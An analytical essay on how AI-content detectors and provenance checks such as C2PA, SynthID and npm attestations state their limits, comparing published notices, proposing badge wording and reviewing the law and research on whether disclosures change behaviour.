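Forensic scientists learned to state error rates after serious failures. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had made erroneous statements about hair comparisons in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. The US Department of Justice now forbids its fingerprint examiners from claiming that their method is infallible or has a zero error rate. In 2016 a council of presidential science advisers recommended telling juries that, given the size of the studies, the false positive rate for fingerprint comparisons could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according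 to another.

The same practice would help with AI detectors. Hive's tool flagged none of the 15 real photographs in NewsGuard's test, but the sample is so small that the tool's actual false positive rate could be as high as 18%.

Forensic scientists also report likelihood ratios. For a hypothesis H, such as "this text carries the watermark", the ratio is

LR = P(result | H) / P(result | not H),

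and the odds of H after the test are the odds before it multiplied by LR. The expert supplies the ratio, and the judge or reader supplies the earlier odds from other evidence.

OpenAI has published figures that could go in a limit statement for textGrain, its text watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones, the best and worst results among the 24 official EU languages.

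| | Spanish | Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| LR if the detector finds the mark | 69 | 42 |
| Chance that the text is marked, if 1% of texts are | 41% | 30% |
| LR if it finds nothing | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Chance that the text is marked, if half of texts are | 24% | 37% |

OpenAI also describes the test, which used 500 synthetic English prompts translated into the other languages, and says that a stronger setting improves detection in the languages where it is weaker. But the help page doesn't give the length of the texts or the detection rate after editing, both of which matter a great deal for a watermark. OpenAI restricts the text detector to approved institutions, and the page has no error rates for the image and audio checks that anyone can run.

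A limit statement should give both the permanent limits of the method and the limits of the particular result, such as a revocation check that the validator skipped. US auditors have to do something similar. When they give an opinion on a company's internal controls over financial reporting, which applies to a stated date, they must warn that such controls "may not prevent or detect misstatements" and may become inadequate as conditions change. This warning is nearly identical in every report, so investors learn nothing from it about a particular company. Since 2019, auditors of large US companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters", the especially difficult judgments in that year's audit.

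### Published notices compared

Several organisations publish partial limit statements. C2PA does so in its explainer for the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI do so in help pages about their marks. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* covers the checks in Gemini, and npm's *Generating provenance statements* covers attestations on software packages.

| Part | C2PA | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | npm |
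|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Record is well-formed, untampered and tied to the file | Claude may have processed the content | An OpenAI tool likely processed the content | Google's AI made or edited all or part of it | Package links to its source and build instructions |
| Who vouches | The signer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, or the company that signed the credential | The build service and the registry |
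| Assumptions and adversary | Trust in the signer; impersonators | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A compromised registry |
| Error rates | False match "practically impossible" | None | For text only | None | None |
| Not covered | Truth | Authorship, later changes | Accuracy, ownership, context, extent of AI use | Other companies' AI | Malicious code |
| Failed or missing result | Missing: no reason for distrust | Missing: may still be AI | Missing: may still be AI | Missing: not Google's AI; failed: several causes | Not explained |
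| Date and version | Not stated | List of models | List of products and formats | Credential versions supported | Advice to update the tool |

The entry on missing results in Google's help page is wrong. Google writes that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but acknowledges further down the page that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. Google explains failed credentials better, saying that the cause may be an unrecorded edit, an unsupported version or a bug in the program that made the file.

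Google's tools also differ in scope. Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that the separate SynthID Detector also covers content from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. The two tools can therefore give different answers about the same ChatGPT picture even when both work correctly, so anyone who passes on a result needs to name the tool.

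Some notices state the limits correctly but overstate the guarantee. C2PA warns that its credentials don't establish truth, but also claims that any alteration to the file, "however insignificant", would break the match. This is false for parts of the file that the hash doesn't cover. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* warns that a camera will sign a photograph of an AI picture without flagging it, but also says that because credentials are signed, "you can trust the information they provide".

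Anthropic says that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". The reasons it gives are about what the mark means. They don't cover how often the detector is wrong, so a reader can't tell whether to expect one false positive in a hundred texts or one in a million.

C2PA tells people not to distrust media for lacking credentials, but IPTC (2026) hopes that missing credentials will eventually be "signal enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy". A badge designer shouldn't treat missing credentials as a warning yet, because too few publishers sign their pictures.

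npm's warning is plain: provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". But npm put it on a page about how to publish packages. Someone who installs packages and runs the verification command sees output such as "74 packages have verified attestations", with no warning. On the website, npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to look for a green check mark, and says they can "validate that an authorized user published a package". That would have been false of TanStack's malicious packages.

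A mock-up from OpenSSF improves on the check mark. It says that GitHub Actions uploaded the package to npm "using the source and build instructions detailed above", and names who signed the statement. Even this wording would have been too strong for TanStack's packages, because the attacker's program bypassed the normal publishing step.

OpenAI states some of its check's limits on the public page where people run it. OpenAI says there that the tool looks for signals that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools" and covers only OpenAI's own tools, but the warnings about accuracy and context are on the help page. The tool's results have sometimes been worded less carefully. In a small trial, iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI’s image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, the tool reported two ChatGPT pictures as generated with OpenAI tools, although a watermark alone can't show whether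 a picture was generated or only edited with them. For a Gemini picture, it correctly reported only that it could not confirm the origin.

OpenAI's check gives software less explanation than it gives people. The sample automated response in its developer guide, *Content provenance*, has separate results for the credential and the watermark and no overall verdict, which makes the two results harder to confuse. But the credential's `outcome` field is `not_detected` whether the credential is missing, invalid or from another company, so a program has to read a second field to tell these apart. The sample has no fields for error rates, limits or the file's hash. OpenAI advises human review for high-stakes decisions, but only in the guide, which an agent that calls the service may never read.

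### Rewriting the badge

Suppose the Courier's photograph of the dam has a green "Verified" badge. Before replacing the badge, the designer has to find out who is vouching for what. IPTC explains that in current practice the editing or publishing tool signs the manifest, and the publisher adds its identity with a separate certificate. IPTC keeps a Verified News Publishers List for these certificates, but it checks only that an organisation publishes news, not whether the news is true. A "verified publisher" badge could therefore mislead readers in the same way as the "Verified" badge.

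IPTC also recommends that publishers, for now, strip earlier records from a picture and sign a new one that includes only what they are willing to attest. This protects sources, because many tools can't yet remove sensitive details properly. It also means that readers can't check the camera's signature and have to rely on the newspaper for the time and place. Suppose the Courier did this on Tuesday 1 December 2026. The one-line result could be:

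> From the Courier. Picture unchanged since 1 December 2026. Comments not checked.

One line has room for only one limit, so the designer should choose the one that readers are most likely to miss. In a neighbourhood group, that is the comment beside the picture. On the Courier's own website, it might be the caption. A reader who clicks on the line would see a short explanation:

> The Courier signed this picture and its record, and neither has changed since. According to the Courier, a camera took the picture at the Arden dam on the morning of 1 December 2026 and an editor cropped it. This check cannot confirm that account, or anything people write about the picture or conclude from it. We assume that nobody has stolen the Courier's signing key. We did not check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. We ran the check on 5 December 2026.

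The record for software can contain more detail:

```json
{
  "file_sha256": "9f2c...e41b",
  "checked_at": "2026-12-05T09:30:00Z",
  "validator": "ExampleCheck 3.1",
  "publisher": "The Courier",
  "publisher_certificate_issuer": "Example Trust",
  "publisher_statements": [
    "captured by camera, Arden dam, 2026-12-01",
    "cropped"
  ],
  "checks": {
    "file_hash": "passed",
    "tool_signature": "passed",
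    "publisher_signature": "passed",
    "revocation": "not_checked"
  },
  "outside_hash": ["embedded_record"],
  "assumes": ["keys_not_stolen", "publisher_accurate"],
  "does_not_show": ["scene_truth", "caption_truth", "comment_truth"],
  "error_rate": null
}
```

The limits are fixed codes because software can compare a code with a proposed action more reliably than it can interpret a sentence. The error rate field is empty because a signature check isn't statistical. For a watermark, that field should contain the false positive rate, the detection rate and a description of the test material. The relying party would then add its own rules about what the Courier may speak about and what the picture may be used for.

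The file's hash ties the result to one picture. Schenk found that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the second, a mistake that a hash in the result could have exposed. The validator should also sign the record so that others can distinguish it from a copy that somebody typed. The signature would prove only that the validator reported this result.

The badge also needs wording for the other results.

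| What the validator finds | One-line result |
|---|---|
| The hash does not match | This file has changed since signing. We can't tell what changed or why. |
| The issuer is not on the trust list | Signature intact, but we can't confirm who signed. |
| The certificate has expired and there is no timestamp | We can't confirm when this was signed. The picture may be unchanged. |
| There is no record | No signed record found. Most genuine pictures have none. |
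| The service is unavailable | Not checked. Try again later. |

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on AI-generated content require marks more often than they require detectors, and none requires a full limit statement.

| Rules | Marks | Detector | Limits of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, and its code of practice | Yes | Yes | Results must be clear and name the technique, but a list of limits is not required |
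| California's AI Transparency Act | Yes, except for text | Yes | No |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | No public one, but platforms must check uploads | Only through graded labels |
| US and EU rules against deceptive claims | No | No | Only if leaving a limit out would mislead customers |

Companies whose AI systems were already on the market when Article 50 took effect in August had until 2 December to add marks, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50 also requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made or altered them.

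The voluntary code comes closest to requiring a limit statement. Under European Commission rules for signatories, users must be able to download a signed result with the file's hash, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. Companies must also measure their error rates on varied content, but the code doesn't expressly require them to publish the figures. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no common benchmarks exist yet, so companies will start with their own tests. Their error rates may therefore not be comparable.

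The code encourages, but does not require, companies to help people interpret results. However, under the code, a detector is effective only if people can "understand the meaning of the detection results". A regulator could argue that a tool fails this test if its users routinely take "not detected" to mean "not AI".

The EU has been stricter about where chatbot notices appear. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions or documentation, and notices too general for the interaction. It also warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. The guidelines cover notices that tell people they are talking to an AI, not the results of watermark checks, but the same reasoning applies to a limit stated only on a help page.

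Unmarked text may still come from an AI company that is complying fully with the law. The code doesn't require companies to watermark very short text, and Garina reports that ordinary edits such as grammar correction generally fall outside Article 50.

California's act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026. These companies must provide a free detector for their own images, video and audio, and put a hidden disclosure in that content. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must name the company, the system and its version, and give the time the content was created. The act doesn't require the detector to explain what a negative result means.

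China's measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden ones in file metadata. Platforms must label an upload as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as "suspected" if the platform only finds traces of AI. These labels roughly indicate how strong the evidence is, but they don't give an error rate.

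Laws against deceptive claims apply to any company that advertises a check. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading omissions as well as false statements, and it expects companies to have evidence for their claims, as its case against Workado showed. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics. A company that makes no broad claim may have no duty under these laws to publish its tool's limits. But if it advertises that the tool "proves authenticity", a correction on a help page may not be enough, because the FTC does not accept fine print that contradicts the main claim.

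## Whether stating limits changes what people do

Even when a company states a check's limits beside its main claim, readers may draw the same conclusions as they would without them. Few experiments have tested this with provenance checks. Disclosure has a longer record in auditing and professional advice, where the results are mixed at best.

### Adding a disclaimer to a label

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much detail an AI label should give. The 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, each rated six AI-generated pictures, three of harmless subjects such as mountains and three of sensitive ones such as protests. The basic label was "AI-generated". The moderate label added a description of the picture and the name of the AI model. The maximum label also had a disclaimer that the picture might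 not accurately represent real events. Each participant saw each label on two pictures.

Only the disclaimer separates the maximum label from the moderate one, so the first column of figures shows what the disclaimer added.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Maximum compared with moderate | Maximum compared with basic |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the label is | +0.58 | +0.70 |
| How informative it is | +0.45 | +1.15 |
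| How helpful it is | No significant difference | +0.98 |
| How trustworthy it is | No significant difference | +0.55 |
| How believable the picture is | No significant effect of label | No significant effect of label |

Participants thought the disclaimer was informative, but it didn't significantly affect whether they believed the picture, would share it, or would look for more information. A small effect is still possible because, with about 210 ratings per label, the experiment could easily have missed a 0.2-point difference in believability. The statement about ChatGPT on the British news article had a smaller effect than that. But these participants were looking at the labels more closely than most people would in a real feed.

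The disclaimer gave people a reason to doubt a picture. A limit statement on the Courier's photograph has to do something harder, which is to keep readers trusting the signed record without extending that trust to a stranger's comment. Nobody seems to have tested such a statement on people. In the closest test, with the AI agent choosing software packages, a note attached to the exact false sentence worked far better than a general warning.

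Other kinds of detail have changed behaviour. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which detailed disclosures about AI use in news made readers check sources more often. They also trusted the news less and subscribed less, although they had said they preferred the detail. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants rated false passages slightly higher than true ones when there was no label, at 6.28 against 5.78. A score showing how well evidence supported a passage's claims helped them tell true from false better than a plain AI label did. The score gave readers evidence about the claims themselves, which a provenance check can't supply.

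Jia and colleagues propose a more useful test, in which researchers would follow one picture from its creation to a dispute over it, show each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have, and measure the quality of the decision. For the dam photograph, that would mean counting the people who wrongly left home rather than those who rated the label as clear.

### Longer audit reports

Company auditors have dealt with a similar misunderstanding for decades. They promise "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no major misstatement, meaning high confidence but not certainty. The difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors provide is called the audit expectation gap. Quick (2020) reviews the research in *The audit expectation gap*. In a 1994 US survey by Epstein and Geiger, 47% of investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained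 no major errors, and 71% wanted it for fraud, which is harder to detect because people conceal it.

Better explanations can close only part of this gap. In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Porter attributed 34% of it to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but the standards didn't require, and 16% to auditors performing their existing duties badly. ACCA, an international accountancy body, argues that misunderstanding and poor performance need separate remedies. Porter's percentages depend on a list of 30 possible duties, so they don't carry over to media checks, but the distinction between unreasonable and reasonable expectations does. Explanations can address the unreasonable expectation that a credential proves a caption. But users can reasonably expect a validator to reject a revoked certificate, and if it doesn't, the remedy is to make it check.

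Researchers have tested longer audit reports that explain what auditors do and don't do. *The expanded audit report* (Innes, Brown and Hatherly, 1997) compared the views of auditors and users on 18 aspects of an audit. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of them with the short report and on 10 with the longer one. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) reports an experiment with German auditors and users of accounts, in which explanations required by an international standard did not reduce the gap between the two groups' views.

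Quick's review helps explain the mixed results. In several studies, longer reports changed beliefs about the points they covered but left other misunderstandings in place. One early experiment found a halo effect, in which readers of the longer report expected more of auditors on matters it did not mention. A statement of limits could have the same effect if readers took its care as a sign that the picture was reliable in every other way. This is a reason to name the most likely mistake, such as trusting the comment beside the photograph, rather than rely on general caution.

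Teaching has worked better. Students who took an auditing course misunderstood audits less afterwards, and *Audit expectation gap* (Fadzly and Ahmad, 2004) found that reading material corrected some of Malaysian investors' misconceptions. But Quick doubts that anyone can educate millions of people who rely on audits, and far more people look at photographs, spending less time on each than an investor might spend on a company's accounts. The point viewers need to learn is simpler, though, because a credential makes a narrower claim than an audit opinion.

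### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave people worse off. In their experiment, 147 students estimated the value of coins in jars. Clients saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers could examine the jar closely and gave each client a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and some of these advisers' clients saw a notice about how their adviser was paid.

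Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write the notice by hand.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (true average $18.16): advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
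| Coins: client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses (true average $190,384): advice | About $204,000 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: client's estimate | About $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: client's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict. Clients also discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. In the experiment with houses, disclosure raised the average advice by about $19,000, while clients increased their discount by about $14,000.

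The coin results are hard to interpret because most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed clients towards the truth. With disclosure, clients' average estimate was almost exactly right, but their individual estimates were further off than without it. The houses are a better test because people judged those prices more accurately. There, the rise in clients' estimates was not statistically significant, but their earnings fell by more than a third, which was significant.

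Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect clients to discount their advice. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the client has been warned.

A later direct replication of the house experiment confirmed that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure. It found little or no effect on clients' estimates, accuracy or discounting, but when its results were combined with the original results, clients still earned less with disclosure. Other experiments have had different results for advisers. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found as much deception with disclosure as without it, and advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing their interests.

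Disclosure has also reduced bias in some experiments, where clients got feedback on past advice, could punish bad advisers, or dealt with advisers who had strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. In one, any client who imposed a penalty could be certain that the adviser had given bad advice. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection is fair, because a patient can rarely tell whether a disappointing treatment resulted from biased advice or bad luck.

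The effect on advisers might extend to a company's marketers, who could feel freer to advertise that a tool "proves authenticity" once a help page lists the exceptions, though nobody seems to have tested this. It doesn't extend to the validator itself, because adding a disclaimer doesn't change the software's result.

The effect on clients is more relevant. Cain argues that disclosure works only if people can estimate how much the problem has affected the information, and then correct for it. A client who learns that an adviser earns more from high estimates still doesn't know whether to subtract $5,000 or $50,000. A good limit statement can be more helpful. Readers who see "Comments not checked" know exactly which inference to avoid, and an experienced user can use an error rate to calculate how much a result means. Cain expects disclosure to help people who deal with the same problem repeatedly,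 such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. Fact-checkers do too, but most people in a neighbourhood group don't.

### Ignored warnings and protected companies

People may ignore limit statements, even specific ones. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer 50% above or below the true figure. One group learned that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted their answer to be too high, and another that the person wanted it too low. Other students learned that the suggestion was random, or got a vague warning that somebody might be trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Each warning went to only about 28 students, but the result fits a large body of research on the influence of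 irrelevant numbers.

Those students had to undo the effect of a number they had already seen. Readers of a badge may do better if they see its limit with its result, before they draw a conclusion. Software can also enforce a limit that people would overlook, for example by refusing to issue a flood alert from a photograph alone. A statement of limits can be worthwhile even if few people read it, because the journalists, lawyers and developers who do can correct others.

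The objection that disclaimers mainly protect companies is harder to answer. Innes and colleagues observed that the longer audit report let the profession improve its status without changing its work or becoming more accountable. Cain and Banker think the most serious danger is that disclosure replaces efforts to remove the conflict of interest. A badge's small print could similarly replace efforts to improve the check. "We did not check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate" is honest, but the reader would be better off if the validator ran that check.

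Companies should therefore fix the limits they reasonably can and disclose the rest. No validator can confirm that the dam is sound, but stating that limit doesn't excuse careless work. Regulators can also refuse to accept disclosure as a defence when the company could have removed the fault cheaply.

### Help for attackers and for liars

Publishing a check's weaknesses may also help attackers. With Content Credentials this adds little risk, because the specification is already public and an attacker can read which parts of a file the hash may leave out. Readers are unlikely to know this. A company may reasonably withhold the details of a newly discovered flaw until it has a fix, but in the meantime it can still warn people not to rely on the check.

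Watermark detectors need more secrecy. Publishing an average error rate gives attackers little help, but showing an exact score for each upload makes it easier to remove a watermark by trial and error. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens a detector to the public. A company can publish its test results and still give the public only a simple answer about each file.

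Limit statements may also add to what researchers call the liar's dividend. *Unspectacular Feed* explains that people who know AI can fabricate evidence may accept the claim that real evidence "looks like AI", which lets those responsible escape accountability. For example, a mayor who wants to deny that any water came over the Arden dam could quote the Courier's notice that the check "cannot confirm that account" and leave out the statement that the picture is unchanged since the newspaper signed it.

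Research on doctors suggests that disclosure can lower trust in innocent people. US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors for publication. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* used a survey of 1,388 adults and found that public disclosure was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew their doctors had received payments. But *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* found no overall change in trust among US patients who received letters about their doctors' conflicts of interest. About a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later trusted their doctor more.

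These results make it plausible that stating limits can do harm, but conflicts of interest concern a person's motives, and most limits of a signature check don't. Hiding the limits is also risky. If a newspaper has promised that signed photographs are proof, one forged credential gives a mayor a reason to dismiss them all. In focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, many participants thought that seeing mislabelled images would make them lose confidence in AI labels, though some could tolerate occasional mistakes. Telling people in advance that mistakes happen might reduce that loss of confidence.

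The wording can also make selective quotation harder. The sentence "The Courier vouches for where and when this was taken; the signature shows it is unchanged" includes both the limit and the evidence, so a mayor who quoted only part of it would still be quoting something that supports the photograph.

### Which results to show

Experts disagree about how much of a check's result the public should see. Young and colleagues favour showing the public only high-confidence results, because they worry that people will trust a weak match too much. *Unspectacular Feed* instead aims to show viewers an AI detector's accuracy, error rates, test conditions and known failures, so that they can judge its results for themselves.

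Experiments give mixed evidence on whether stating limits changes what people do. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, readers made good use of a graded evidence score. *Managing Expectations* (2025) tested how MBA students, acting as investors, responded to two levels of assurance on companies' sustainability reports, "reasonable" and the weaker "limited". The students noticed the difference, but lowered their confidence in the weaker level too little compared with experienced auditors. People might therefore still trust a badge marked "low confidence" more than they should.

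The choice affects people differently.

| Person | Only high-confidence results | All results, with their uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Casual reader | Sees fewer misleading results, but may miss a correct warning | Sees more warnings, but may trust weak ones too much |
| Journalist or fact-checker | Needs special access to weaker signals | Can combine weak signals with other evidence |
| Witness with unsigned footage | Gets no support from the check | May benefit from an explanation, or suffer from a false AI result |
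| Official who wants to dismiss real footage | Has no weak result to quote | Can quote a weak result as if it were proof |
| Attacker who wants to remove a watermark | Learns little from each attempt | Can use detailed scores to improve the attack |

Journalists have the strongest case for seeing everything, because they can follow up a weak signal, such as a possible soft-hash match, before they publish. Young and colleagues accept this and suggest that validators might relay weaker signals to journalists and civil society organisations, who use them as one part of a longer investigation. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a large newspaper will get access more easily than a freelance reporter or a small human rights group, who may need it just as much.

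People who document abuses are in the most difficult position. If a bystander uses an old phone that can't sign video to film police beating a protester, a validator that shows only high-confidence results will display nothing, as it would for an AI-generated fake with no provenance record. Today that does little harm, because most genuine videos have no record either. But Young and colleagues expect people to become more suspicious of unsigned media as credentials spread. Validators might then also need to show that they can't establish a file's provenance, and people would need other evidence to judge the file. Young and colleagues give citizens' footage of human rights abuses as an example.

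If a public detector wrongly reports a 70% chance that a bystander's video is AI-generated, the police can publish a screenshot of that number, and people who see it may not see the note about error rates beneath it. Full disclosure of the uncertainty would help a human rights investigator, but the bystander would be better off if the public tool gave no percentage.

The two sides have some common ground, because Young and colleagues also want verification sites to explain when they can't reach a conclusive result. A public validator could show strong results and explain in plain words why the others are inconclusive. It could share uncertain scores only with investigators, through an application process that small organisations can use, and publish its overall error rates. The public would then miss some correct warnings, such as the one about the screenshot of the invented flood. A fact-checker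 with access to the detector could still find the watermark, but perhaps not before the picture had spread.
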